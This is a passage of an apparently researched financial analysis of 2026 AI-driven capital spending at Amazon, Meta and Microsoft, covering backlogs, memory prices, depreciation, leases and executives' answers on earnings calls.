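Amazon's backlog, most of it from AWS, was $364 billion at the end of March. It had been $244 billion three months earlier, according to VectorShift's summary of Amazon's February results. During the quarter, OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion commitment to AWS by $100 billion over eight years. That agreement could account for most of the $120 billion increase.

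The $364 billion backlog did not include a $100 billion agreement with Anthropic, because the two companies amended their contract after the quarter ended. Adding it would bring the backlog to about $464 billion, and OpenAI and the new Anthropic agreement would make up about half of that. Amazon would then depend on two AI developers about as heavily as Microsoft depended on OpenAI at the end of 2025.

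Amazon's contracts had an average of 5.5 years left, so they were less exposed to the mismatch between contract length and server lifetime that Moerdler had raised about Microsoft's backlog.

However, Amazon said in its filing that the amount and timing of revenue from these contracts depend on how much customers use and on whether Amazon meets its obligations. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements both include obligations about the performance of AWS's chips, so some of the revenue could be at risk if a chip underperforms.

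Amazon is also helping to finance both customers. It invested $15 billion in OpenAI in the first quarter and agreed to invest another $35 billion if OpenAI meets certain milestones or goes public. After the quarter ended, it invested $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more as it delivers computing capacity. Amazon's funding for the two customers could total $75 billion, compared with the $200 billion value of their new agreements.

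Some of the money that Amazon earns from these agreements may therefore have come from Amazon itself. In return for its investments, Amazon receives securities that may gain value. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2025, and it valued the resulting holdings at about $74 billion at the end of March. But those holdings would offer little protection if Anthropic could not pay for its computing, because Anthropic would then also be worth much less.

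### The delay between paying and earning

Jassy's letter also addressed why such heavy spending would hurt free cash flow at first. His account runs roughly as follows:

1. Amazon pays for data centers, power, chips, servers and networking equipment in 2026.
2. Much of what AWS buys that year begins to earn money only in 2027 and 2028.
3. Until then, the payments reduce free cash flow, while the revenue from earlier, smaller investments is too low to make up for them.
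4. As the new capacity comes into use, revenue and free cash flow rise.

Under its agreement with Amazon, OpenAI committed to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, the AI chip that AWS designs. OpenAI's use will begin to increase only in 2027, but Amazon has to pay for at least some of the capacity before then.

Fast growth can keep free cash flow negative even when every investment is profitable. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on equipment that brings in $3 billion of cash in each of the next five years, or $15 billion in all. If it spends the same amount every year, by the sixth year it collects $15 billion and spends $10 billion. If it instead increases its spending by 50% a year, it collects about $40 billion in the sixth year and spends $76 billion.

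Jassy said Amazon had been through this cycle during AWS's first period of rapid growth and had liked the results. The precedent is encouraging, but cash flow is weak in the early years whether or not the equipment eventually pays for itself.

AWS's profits are better evidence, but like Google Cloud's, they did not yet reflect most of the cost of the new equipment. AWS's operating margin was 37.7% in the first quarter, up from 35.0% in the previous quarter but down from 39.5% a year earlier. Its depreciation had risen 66% over the year to $7.3 billion, but that was less than a fifth of the value of the property and equipment it added in the quarter.

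### Memory prices and Amazon's chips

Memory prices were rising when Amazon repeated its forecast. To keep the same budget, Amazon would have to buy less equipment, save money elsewhere, or have already allowed for the increase. It had reason to allow for it, since its February release listed memory chips among the supply risks to its results. Amazon repeated the warning in the same words in its April release, without giving a figure for the cost.

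Amazon seems unlikely to have cut equipment, because AWS was short of capacity and had just signed contracts. Savings elsewhere did not cover the whole cost for long, since Amazon raised the forecast to $220 billion in July and attributed the increase to memory (Fortune, 2026). The forecast probably stayed the same in April because the February figure allowed for some increase in prices and "about" left room for a little more.

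Amazon's own chips may have helped keep its forecast unchanged. By designing them itself, Amazon avoids paying another designer's profit margin, although it still pays for manufacturing. Amazon received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the 12 months before its April release, and more than half were its own Trainium chips. It was still buying GPUs from Nvidia, the leading supplier, and planned to deploy more than a million of them starting in 2026.

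Memory prices affect Amazon even though it designs its own processors, because its Trainium chips need memory too. Amazon expects Trainium4, due in 2027, to have twice the high-bandwidth memory of Trainium3.

The Trainium chips were also a reason to spend. Anthropic had secured up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium capacity, in addition to OpenAI's two gigawatts. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025. Unlike the TPUs that Alphabet sells outright, the Trainium chips for OpenAI will remain part of AWS, so they count toward Amazon's capex.

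Jassy said in April that the chips business had passed a run rate of $20 billion. That figure covered Trainium, Graviton (Amazon's general-purpose processor) and a third line of chips, Nitro. Amazon's February figure of more than $10 billion covered only Trainium and Graviton, so the business did not necessarily double in three months.

### AWS, warehouses and satellites

In February Jassy said the $200 billion would go "predominantly" to AWS, and most of AWS's share would be for AI. Amazon did not publish a breakdown of the forecast, but its filing shows how much property and equipment each part of the company added in the first quarter.

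| Part of Amazon | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $20.5 billion | $41.5 billion | 76% |
| North America | $5.1 billion | $11.1 billion | 20% |
| International | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion | 3% |
| Corporate | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | 1% |
| Total | $27.4 billion | $54.8 billion | 100% |

These figures include leased equipment and equipment Amazon had received but not yet paid for, so the total is $11.5 billion higher than its cash capex.

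The table also shows that Fitzgerald's estimate of AWS's share, more than 90%, was too high. He used the same $41.5 billion for AWS, which includes unpaid equipment, but divided it by a total for Amazon that doesn't. With unpaid equipment included in both figures, AWS's share was 76%, about the same as a year earlier. The rest of the company accounted for the other $13.2 billion, nearly twice as much as in the first quarter of 2025, so Amazon's other businesses still make its capex hard to compare with that of the other three companies.

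If the same split held all year, AWS would receive roughly $150 billion of the $200 billion and the rest of Amazon about $50 billion. That $50 billion would cover some computing as well as warehouses and delivery. Amazon divides the cost of its servers among its businesses according to use, so the North American and international figures include computing for its online stores and other services. It does not disclose the warehouse and delivery portion.

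Satellites probably account for very little of the forecast, even though Jassy named them among the reasons for it. Amazon is building Leo, a network to provide internet access from low orbit, and had more than 250 satellites in place by April. It currently expenses most of the cost of developing the network, including production and launches, immediately rather than counting it as capex.

Amazon plans to count some of these costs as capex once the service is commercially viable. Its reported capex could then rise even if its satellite spending stays the same. Amazon's planned purchase of Globalstar, a satellite company valued at about $10.9 billion including debt, does not affect the 2026 forecast because it is an acquisition and Amazon expects to complete it in 2027.

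### What remained to be spent, and the cash to pay for it

Amazon's first-quarter cash capex was $43.2 billion, which left about $156.8 billion of the forecast for the last three quarters. To meet the forecast, Amazon would have to spend an average of $52.3 billion a quarter, 21% more than in the first. Alphabet would need an increase of 35–44% to meet its own forecast.

Judging by Amazon's 2025 spending, $200 billion might have been too low. Its capex averaged 43% more per quarter in the last three quarters of 2025 than in the first. The same increase in 2026 would have brought the year's total to about $229 billion. Some of the later payments would be for equipment that Amazon had already received.

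In the 12 months to the end of March, Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 30% to $148.5 billion, but its cash capex grew by 67% to $147.3 billion. That left free cash flow of $1.2 billion, down 95% from $25.9 billion a year earlier.

In the first quarter alone, free cash flow was negative $17.2 billion, compared with negative $7.2 billion a year earlier. The first quarter is usually weak because Amazon pays many of its suppliers after the holiday season, so the 12-month figure is a better guide. Net income rose from $17.1 billion to $30.3 billion, but the latest figure included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Amazon's Anthropic investments, which brought in no cash.

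Amazon's full-year free cash flow for 2026 was likely to be negative. Operating cash flow would have to rise 43% from 2025 to cover $200 billion of capex, and growth of 30% would leave a shortfall of about $19 billion. That shortfall would not include Amazon's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, which its definition of free cash flow leaves out.

Amazon raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter and ended March with $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, $20 billion more than at the end of December. It expected to raise more financing during 2026. It had also signed leases that had not yet begun, with $106.3 billion of payments due over their terms. The $200 billion forecast does not include these payments.

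Amazon could still have reduced its spending if demand had weakened, because it can generally cancel its open purchase orders for equipment, in full or in part. Cutting capacity it had promised to customers would have been harder.

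## Meta: $125–145 billion

Meta raised its 2026 capital spending forecast from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, which was 73% to 101% above its 2025 spending. The range was still $20 billion wide, although a third of the year had passed. S&P Global (2026) reported that the new forecast exceeded analysts' expectations and that Meta's shares fell after the announcement.

Meta attributed the increase to higher component pricing in 2026 and, "to a lesser extent", to data center costs for capacity it would need in later years. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that most of the increase came from component costs, particularly memory. "Most" implies more than $5 billion, but Meta did not publish a split. Microsoft, by contrast, estimated that component prices added $25 billion to its own forecast.

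Meta attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices, and also to extra data center spending. Neither would add to its computing capacity in 2026, because the higher prices apply to servers it already planned to buy and the extra data center spending is for later years. S&P Global reversed Meta's order, listing faster investment in AI infrastructure ahead of component costs.

### Why memory prices rose

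Servers use three main kinds of memory. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stacked form of DRAM that sits next to an AI chip, and NAND flash stores data permanently.

The market research firm TrendForce tracks contract prices, which memory manufacturers negotiate with their large customers. The table shows its figures for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM. The first two come from the electronics news site Evertiq (2026) and its *DRAM prices surge* (2026). The third comes from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), published four weeks before Meta's results.

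| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | actual |
| January–March 2026 | +93–98% | actual |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | forecast on March 31 |

Together, the first two increases nearly tripled the price in six months. If the forecast for the second quarter was right, conventional DRAM would cost four to five times as much as in the summer of 2025.

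Much of the demand came from cloud companies. AI work was shifting from training models to inference, or running finished models for users. Evertiq explained that cloud companies were therefore adding general-purpose servers alongside their AI servers, so they needed ordinary server memory as well as the specialized kinds.

Manufacturers could not expand production fast enough. In January TrendForce reported that they were devoting new capacity and their most advanced production to server memory and HBM, which left less for other products. Some also moved flash production lines to DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), so the shortage spread to flash. Industry DRAM revenue rose 81% in the first quarter, to $97 billion. Conventional DRAM prices rose by a larger percentage, so manufacturers probably sold little more memory than before.

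Competition among buyers pushed prices up further. TrendForce (2026) reported that manufacturers had almost no inventory and that cloud companies were increasingly willing to pay more, which led other customers to do the same to secure supply. Meta and the other three companies are among the world's largest buyers of servers, so their own spending helped raise the prices they paid.

Much of the increase was also unexpected. When Meta gave its first forecast on January 28, TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 55–60% in the first quarter. Five days later, TrendForce raised that estimate to 90–95%, and the actual increase was slightly larger. Meta may have allowed for higher memory prices in January, but probably not for a rise this large.

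The increases later slowed. In July, TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast that server DRAM prices would rise by only 13–18% in the third quarter, partly because several US cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that limited what suppliers could charge them.

Higher memory prices can add a lot to a company's server budget. Suppose a company plans to buy 100,000 servers for $50,000 each, including $10,000 of memory. If memory doubles in price, each server costs $60,000 and the total rises 20%, from $5 billion to $6 billion. If the company keeps to its original budget, it gets about 17% fewer servers.

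Meta hoped to save money on processors instead. Zuckerberg said the company was deploying more than a gigawatt of chips it was developing with Broadcom and a significant number of AMD chips, alongside new Nvidia systems. These chips may lower the cost of computing, but they all need memory too.

### Why the expense forecast stayed the same

Meta kept its forecast of total 2026 expenses at $162–169 billion. Capex affects that forecast only through depreciation, and equipment bought late in the year adds very little depreciation before the year ends.

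Suppose Meta pays $10 billion for servers and puts them all into use on October 1, 2026. From the start of 2025, Meta set the useful life of certain servers and network equipment at 5.5 years (Meta, 2025). Over 5.5 years, the new servers would depreciate by about $1.82 billion a year, or $152 million a month.

| Year | Capex | Depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Each year from 2027 to 2031 | $0 | $1.82 billion |
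| 2032 | $0 | $0.45 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Less than 5% of the cost would be deducted from profit in 2026. Even if all the servers had gone into use on May 1, two days after Meta raised its capital spending forecast, depreciation for the year would be only $1.2 billion. Either amount could fit within Meta's forecast range for expenses, which was $7 billion wide.

The estimated useful life of a server can affect depreciation more than the timing of its purchase. Meta had depreciated most of its servers over five years, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Extending that to 5.5 years reduced its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

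On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), the analyst Michael Nathanson asked why planned job cuts had not lowered the company's expense forecast. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, replied that the cuts would reduce payroll costs, but that restructuring costs would offset the savings in 2026. She also said that expenses depended heavily on when cloud providers delivered the capacity Meta had agreed to rent. She did not attribute the unchanged forecast to depreciation.

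Meta's expense forecast for the year already allowed for a rapid rise. Expenses were $33.4 billion in the first quarter, so reaching the forecast range would require $43–45 billion in each of the other three. In January, Meta had told investors that infrastructure would account for most of the year's growth in expenses. Depreciation was $6.0 billion in the first quarter, up 54% from a year earlier.

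### The spending left for the rest of 2026

Meta's first-quarter capex of $19.84 billion left $105–125 billion for the last three quarters, or an average of $35–42 billion each. Meta would have to increase its quarterly spending by 77–110% from the first quarter, compared with 35–44% for Alphabet and 21% for Amazon. It had never spent close to $35 billion in a quarter, and its capex in the last quarter of 2025 was $22.1 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

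In 2025, Meta's average quarterly capex after March was 43% higher than in the first quarter. The same increase in 2026 would have brought the year's total to about $105 billion, $20 billion below the bottom of the range.

Meta was probably building more in the first quarter than its payments suggest. It paid $19.0 billion for property and equipment, but its property and equipment grew by about $24 billion before depreciation. The other $5 billion or so was probably equipment and construction that it had not yet paid for. Li had also said in January that more capacity from Meta's own facilities would become available late in the year. In July, Meta still expected to reach the range and raised the bottom of it to $130 billion (Meta, 2026).

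This spending would take most or all of the cash from Meta's operations. Operating cash flow was $32.2 billion in the first quarter and would have to average 9–29% more in the remaining quarters to match capex in those quarters. Meta bought back no shares in the first quarter, after spending $12.8 billion on buybacks a year earlier. Asked on the follow-up call how far Meta would let free cash flow fall, Li said the company was not aiming for a specific level in 2026.

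### Building ahead of demand

Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, asked Li how the results of the 2026 spending might affect capex in 2027. She declined to give a forecast because Meta was still working out how much capacity it would need. She said Meta had so far "continued to underestimate" its computing needs, even while adding capacity quickly. AI had kept advancing, and Meta's teams had kept finding new projects that needed computing. Its employees were also using more computing as they began to manage AI agents that run experiments and build products.

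Meta was therefore short of computing capacity, like Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, but its shortage is weaker evidence that the spending will pay off. Much of the other companies' unmet demand comes from customers who have signed contracts, while Meta's comes from its own teams, which do not pay a market price for the computing they request. When Nathanson asked whether the shortage had slowed revenue growth, Li did not identify any lost revenue. She said Meta's budget process protected the projects most important to revenue and user engagement, and joked that every team would like a little more computing.

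Li said that if Meta instead built too much, it could bring new capacity into use more gradually, or spend less in later years while it grew into what it had already built.

This argument is more convincing for buildings than for servers. A data center without servers loses little of its value in a year, and Meta can postpone buying the equipment to fill it. A server that sits idle for a year uses up nearly a fifth of its 5.5-year useful life, and newer chips may make it obsolete sooner.

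Meta's contracts also limit how far it could cut back. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly filing, lists $237.7 billion of non-cancelable commitments at the end of March. Li said new cloud deals and infrastructure purchases had added $107 billion during the quarter, which is nearly half of the total. Meta added about $24 billion more in April.

Only $42.3 billion of the March total was due in 2026, and some of that was for cloud rental, which does not count as capex. Non-cancelable commitments therefore covered at most 40% of the capex forecast for the rest of the year. In principle, Meta could still have cut its 2026 capex substantially.

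The longer-term obligations are harder to get out of. Besides the commitments due after 2026, Meta had signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers and similar space, with terms of up to 30 years. If demand fell, Meta could still be paying for rented capacity long after it stopped buying servers.

One of Meta's cloud agreements may require it to buy up to $14.7 billion of capacity over five years, but the amount falls if the provider can sell that capacity to someone else.

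### How Meta could earn a return

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft can rent out computing capacity that their own products do not need. Meta had no such business in April, and advertising brought in 98% of its first-quarter revenue. Any equipment it bought had to pay for itself through Meta's own apps and products. In July, eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions* (2026) still objected that Meta had no cloud business selling to other companies.

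Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Zuckerberg in April how he would know that the investment was on course to earn a healthy return. Zuckerberg called this "a very technical question" and said he looks first at whether Meta's models are good enough to support a great product, then at whether people use the product, and then at whether it makes money. Meta had no precise plan for how fast each product would grow. Meta built its existing apps this way, but the approach gave investors no financial target for judging the 2026 spending.

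Meta's best evidence came from advertising. Its ad revenue rose 33% in the first quarter to $55.0 billion. It showed 19% more ads, and the average price per ad rose 12%. Li attributed part of this growth to better AI models for choosing which posts and ads each person sees. Improvements in how Instagram ranks content increased the time people spent on Reels, its short videos, by 10%.

More computing can improve ads because larger models are better at predicting how people will respond. Meta has to choose each ad within milliseconds, so running its largest models every time would be too slow and expensive. Instead, it has usually trained a large model and transferred what that model learned to smaller ones that select the ads. In the second half of 2025, Meta introduced a system that can use a much larger model when a person is estimated to be more likely to respond, for example by buying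 something. Extending this system to more kinds of ads in the first quarter raised the response rate by 1.6% across the main parts of Facebook and Instagram.

Such gains are valuable to a company with as much ad revenue as Meta. Its operating margin was 41%, the same as a year earlier, despite higher depreciation, so revenue was growing fast enough to cover the cost of the equipment already in use. But exchange rates accounted for four percentage points of the revenue growth, and Li also attributed part of the growth to a stronger economy than a year earlier.

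If Meta spent $135 billion in 2026, the middle of the range, and depreciated all of it over 5.5 years, that would add about $25 billion a year in depreciation. This is slightly more than Meta's existing total, at the first quarter's annualized rate. The true figure would be lower because buildings last longer than servers. Ad revenue was growing fast enough to cover such an increase, as it was $13.6 billion higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, but Meta's other costs were rising too.

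Past gains also do not show how much the next $100 billion of equipment would add. In January, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked Li how additional computing power affects ad results. She said she did not have a very precise answer, but she expected Meta's larger models to benefit from more computing power.

Li said the most important use of the new capacity would be running AI agents for billions of people and for businesses. Meta was developing a personal agent to pursue people's goals for them and a business agent to help companies find and serve customers. People were already having more than 10 million conversations a week with an early version of the business agent, up from 1 million at the start of the year.

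These products earned little. Most businesses were using the AI for free, and Li said only that the personal agent might later earn revenue from commissions and a paid premium version. Rapid growth in a free service shows that businesses want to try it, but not how much they would pay. According to S&P Global's summary of the call, Meta expected its AI investments to produce revenue gradually over several years.

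Meta later began to address its lack of a cloud business. In May, Zuckerberg said other companies asked almost every week to use Meta's models or buy its computing capacity, some offering more than Meta had paid, TechRadar reported. He said Meta could sell any surplus. On July 1, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a business to sell surplus capacity, according to The Next Web's *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (2026). About a week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

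The plan to sell spare capacity drew a new criticism. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta money grab is a plea to investors*, argued that it might mean Meta could find no better use for its chips. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) took it as a sign that too few people were using Meta's models. Both readings are hard to reconcile with Li's account of a shortage in April, but Meta could be short of computing this year and still expect a surplus when its larger data centers open. Selling some capacity could also be profitable if buyers really were offering more than Meta had paid.

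Outside sales would protect Meta best if its own products failed while demand for AI elsewhere stayed strong. If demand fell across the industry, Meta would be trying to rent out its servers when Amazon, Microsoft and Google also had spare capacity.

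## Microsoft: about $190 billion

Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion in calendar 2026, nearly as much as Amazon. This was its first forecast for the calendar year. In January, it had said only that its capital spending would fall in the following quarter.

Most earlier discussion of Microsoft's spending used the fiscal year. GeekWire's *Microsoft tops Wall Street expectations, reports accelerating Azure growth*, written just before the April call, said Microsoft was on pace to spend more than $100 billion in fiscal 2026, up from $88.7 billion in fiscal 2025. But Microsoft had already spent $104.3 billion with three months of the fiscal year left.

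The forecast was still 23–25% higher than analysts had expected, and 61% above Microsoft's 2025 spending. The average estimate was $152 billion according to The Irish Times' *Google outpaces rivals as Big Tech’s AI spending plans rise to $725bn*, or $154.6 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026).

In July Microsoft restated the forecast as about $175 billion because an accounting change moved some leases out of capex, and in October it expected about $170 billion, according to 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026).

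### What higher prices added

Hood attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion to higher component prices, which had also led Meta to raise its forecast. Without that $25 billion, Microsoft's forecast would have been about $165 billion, still 7–9% above analysts' estimates. Higher prices therefore explain at most about 70% of the gap between the forecast and those estimates, and probably less, since analysts knew memory prices were rising and may have already included some of the increase.

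Hood did not say which earlier prices she was using for comparison. If she meant 2025 prices, Microsoft's spending would have grown by about 40% in 2026 without the price increase. The $25 billion is not directly comparable with Meta's $10 billion increase, which covers only changes after January.

The table divides the forecast by period. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's quarterly reports and Fitzgerald's total for the year.

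| Period | Capex in 2026 | Part due to higher prices | Capex in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $31.9 billion (actual) | not disclosed | $21.4 billion |
| April–June | over $40 billion | about $5 billion | $24.2 billion |
| July–December | about $118 billion | up to $20 billion | $72.4 billion |
| Full year | about $190 billion | about $25 billion | $118 billion |

Higher prices accounted for more than half of the expected rise of about $8 billion from the first quarter to the second, and new finance leases accounted for some of the rest. Microsoft was therefore probably planning to buy only slightly more equipment in the second quarter than in the first, and most of the growth had to come after June.

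### Whether Microsoft could spend $118 billion in six months

Karl Keirstead, an analyst at UBS, said on the April call that the forecast left perhaps $120 billion for the second half of the year. That would be about $59 billion a quarter, 85% more than in the first quarter. He asked Hood how confident she was that component shortages would not interfere, whether the plan relied more on partners, and how Microsoft would divide the new capacity between its own products and its cloud customers.

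Hood said she felt "quite good" about the physical limits. Some of the money would help bring data centers online, but much of it would buy CPUs, GPUs and storage, which Microsoft can install far faster than it can build a data center. She added that higher prices accounted for part of the increase. If $20 billion of the second-half spending came from higher prices, the rest would average about $49 billion a quarter, 54% more than total capex in the first quarter.

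Microsoft's record in 2025 supports her. It spent 61% of that year's capex in the second half, and the 2026 forecast required 62%. But the forecast also required a much larger dollar increase from the first half to the second, about $46 billion compared with $27 billion in 2025.

Microsoft was also putting equipment to use faster. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use had fallen by nearly 20% in the company's biggest regions since the start of the year. A large data center in Wisconsin had opened six weeks early, and Microsoft had added a gigawatt of capacity in the quarter.

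But a company can install servers quickly only if suppliers deliver them and a building with enough power is ready. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September, although it had forecast more than $50 billion, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026). Hood, who had not answered Keirstead's earlier question about partners, attributed the shortfall to late delivery of some third-party capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

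As for dividing the capacity, Hood expected Microsoft's own products and its cloud customers to keep competing for it. She offered no formula.

### Equipment, buildings and leases

About two thirds of Microsoft's first-quarter capex, or $21 billion, went to short-lived assets. The other $11 billion or so went to long-lived ones, including $4.7 billion of finance leases. If the same split held all year, Microsoft would spend about $127 billion on short-lived assets and $63 billion on long-lived ones.

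The share of short-lived assets had risen. They made up roughly half of capex in July–September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyzes the company for its customers. The shift brings forward both revenue and expenses. A server can start earning revenue soon after it arrives, while a new building earns nothing until it has servers in it. Microsoft was depreciating servers over six years and data centers over 15, so $127 billion of equipment would add about $21 billion a year to its expenses, and $63 billion of buildings only about $4 billion.

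Depreciation on this spending would total about $25 billion a year once everything is in use, or slightly less because land does not depreciate. Microsoft's depreciation was $9.0 billion in the first quarter, or $36 billion at an annual rate, up 55% from a year earlier. About $4 billion of the extra yearly expense would come from higher component prices, which add no capacity.

Finance leases make the quarterly totals uneven because Microsoft counts the full value of each lease when it begins. If a $3 billion lease begins on July 1 instead of June 30, all $3 billion moves into the next quarter's capex. A delay from December to January would also change the calendar-year total.

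Microsoft's quarterly filing shows that new finance leases averaged nearly $8 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025, then fell to $4.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Hood's figure of $4.7 billion seems to use a slightly different measure. Microsoft had also signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. That is more than Meta's $182.9 billion and more than Microsoft's own capex forecast for 2026. The leases start at various times through fiscal 2031, and Microsoft did not say how many were finance leases.

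Leases had also become Microsoft's main form of borrowing. It owed $62.9 billion on finance leases at the end of March, up from $46.2 billion nine months earlier, while its ordinary debt fell from $43.2 billion to $40.3 billion. Alphabet and Amazon were selling tens of billions of dollars of bonds at the time. Microsoft's operations brought in $46.7 billion of cash in the quarter, which covered its equipment payments and left $15.8 billion of free cash flow. It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders.

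At the end of March, Microsoft still owed suppliers $22.6 billion for property and equipment, up from $6.9 billion the previous June. Most of this debt was probably already in its capex, because Microsoft appears to count equipment when it arrives rather than when it pays.

### The reasons Microsoft gave

Hood justified the forecast by pointing to strong demand, growing use of Microsoft's products and efficiency gains. The main evidence was the growth of Azure, the company's cloud computing platform. Its revenue rose 40% from a year earlier, compared with 39% in the previous quarter. Growth beat expectations because Microsoft delivered new capacity earlier in the quarter than planned.

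Azure's growth depends partly on how Microsoft divides up its equipment. Hood said in January that the company first supplies its Copilot products, the AI assistants it sells for office work and programming, then its research teams, and then Azure customers with what remains. She said Azure's growth in the last quarter of 2025 would have exceeded 40% if it had received every GPU that came online in the second half of the year.

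The 40% growth rate therefore understates what outside customers wanted to buy. But some of the shortage came from Microsoft's own teams, whose requests, like those of Meta's teams, are weaker evidence of future revenue than customers' orders.

The shortage was lasting longer than Microsoft had expected. In January the company said the shortage would continue until at least the end of June, as Fortune (2026) reported. In April Hood expected it to last at least through 2026, even with the additional spending. Demand was apparently growing faster than Microsoft could add capacity, although slow deliveries would also have prolonged the shortage.

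Microsoft's backlog was $627 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. About 75% of the increase came in the last three months of 2025. According to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, the backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion that quarter, when OpenAI made a very large commitment to Azure and Microsoft also booked one from Anthropic. In the first quarter of 2026, it rose by only $2 billion, while Alphabet's grew by $222 billion and Amazon's by $120 billion. New contracts signed that quarter can't explain why Microsoft planned to spend so much more than analysts expected.

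Microsoft said in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the backlog. *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways* (Foley, 2026) notes that the company gave no share in April. Excluding OpenAI, the backlog grew 26% over the year. The whole backlog was $315 billion in March 2025, so other customers could have accounted for at most about $397 billion in March 2026. By this rough estimate, OpenAI's share was still more than a third.

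Microsoft expected to recognize only about a quarter of the backlog, or $157 billion, as revenue within 12 months. In fiscal 2026, nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than the developers of leading AI models, so its existing revenue was much less concentrated than the backlog. The dependence on OpenAI would mostly affect later years, when Microsoft would still be depreciating the servers it bought in 2026.

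Two days before the results, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that OpenAI could offer its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI remained a large Azure customer, and Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032 without paying royalties. The change left OpenAI's commitments in place but made it easier for the company to take new business elsewhere.

The backlog grew to $678 billion by the end of June, and Hood said all of that quarter's growth came from customers other than the leading AI developers.

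Hood also cited Microsoft's AI business, whose annualized revenue had grown 123% in a year to more than $37 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, that figure includes AI services on Azure and tools such as Copilot, so it has a broader scope than the $15 billion Amazon reported for AWS. The increase of about $20 billion a year equals about $5 billion a quarter, or about 40% of the growth in Microsoft's total revenue.

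### Moerdler's question about revenue

Mark Moerdler, a Bernstein analyst, said investors were nervous because capex was growing much faster than revenue. In the first quarter, capex rose 49% and revenue 18%. He asked Hood how long the spending would take to produce revenue, and how much of it would replace old equipment or support Microsoft's own products.

Hood gave no figure for either. She said short-lived assets were the part of capital spending to compare with revenue, because a third of the spending went to assets that last 15 years and lease timing could be confusing. She also expected Azure's growth to accelerate in the second half of the year and saw faster growth in business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. She noted that Microsoft had more than $600 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver.

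The gap remains even when buildings are excluded. Spending on short-lived assets rose by more than a fifth, from about $17 billion in July–September 2025 to $21 billion in January–March 2026, while total capex fell 9%.

Comparing revenue with all the equipment Microsoft owns is more useful, because servers bought in earlier years also bring in revenue. The original cost of its servers, network equipment and software rose 44% between June 2025 and March 2026, from $132.8 billion to $190.9 billion, while Azure's revenue took a full year to grow 40%. Some of the equipment was probably not yet in use, and higher memory prices inflated its cost, so capacity grew less than 44%. Moerdler's gap was real, but smaller than the growth rates for capex and total revenue suggest.

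Hood correctly predicted a "modest acceleration" in Azure's growth, which reached 43% in April–June and 48% in July–September. She attributed much of the improvement to getting more work out of existing equipment, so it was not solely a return on new spending. Customers bought the extra capacity almost as soon as Microsoft made it available, which was good evidence of demand.

The evidence from Microsoft 365 was weaker. Revenue from business subscriptions grew 15%, excluding exchange rate changes, up from 14% in the previous quarter. Hood said growth would improve again in the next quarter, but her unadjusted forecast was 13–14%. The improvement appeared only after adjusting for unusually high revenue a year earlier.

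Microsoft had 20 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, out of more than 450 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365. At the list price of $30 a month, the Copilot seats would bring in $7.2 billion a year. Foley reported that many customers were getting discounts of 20–40%, which would reduce the total to $4.3–5.8 billion if everyone got them. Copilot passed 30 million seats by July, but even at full price those would bring in less than $11 billion a year.

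Nadella added that Microsoft now knew where the large markets were, naming office work, programming and security. He said the company would charge for usage as well as for each user. He also argued that it needed capacity ready before demand appeared, because AI models improve suddenly. He said Agent Mode in Excel, which carries out tasks in a spreadsheet, "kind of didn't work until it started working" once a better model became available.

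The Excel example is a fair argument for keeping some capacity in reserve, but it doesn't show how much, so a company could use it to defend almost any budget. His point about pricing is easier to check. Microsoft began charging for usage of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, in June, and Nadella said in July that the product's revenue had "accelerated over 60%" from the previous quarter. That was encouraging, though the quarter included only one month of the new pricing.

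Moerdler had also asked whether profit margins would hold up. Microsoft's overall operating margin was 46%, slightly higher than a year earlier, helped by slower growth in other costs and a smaller workforce. The gross margin of its cloud business, which more directly reflects the cost of running the equipment, had slipped from 68% in the second quarter of 2025 to 66%. It fell to 65% in the second quarter of 2026, before most of the equipment in the $190 billion forecast had arrived.

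## The $725 billion total and how investors responded

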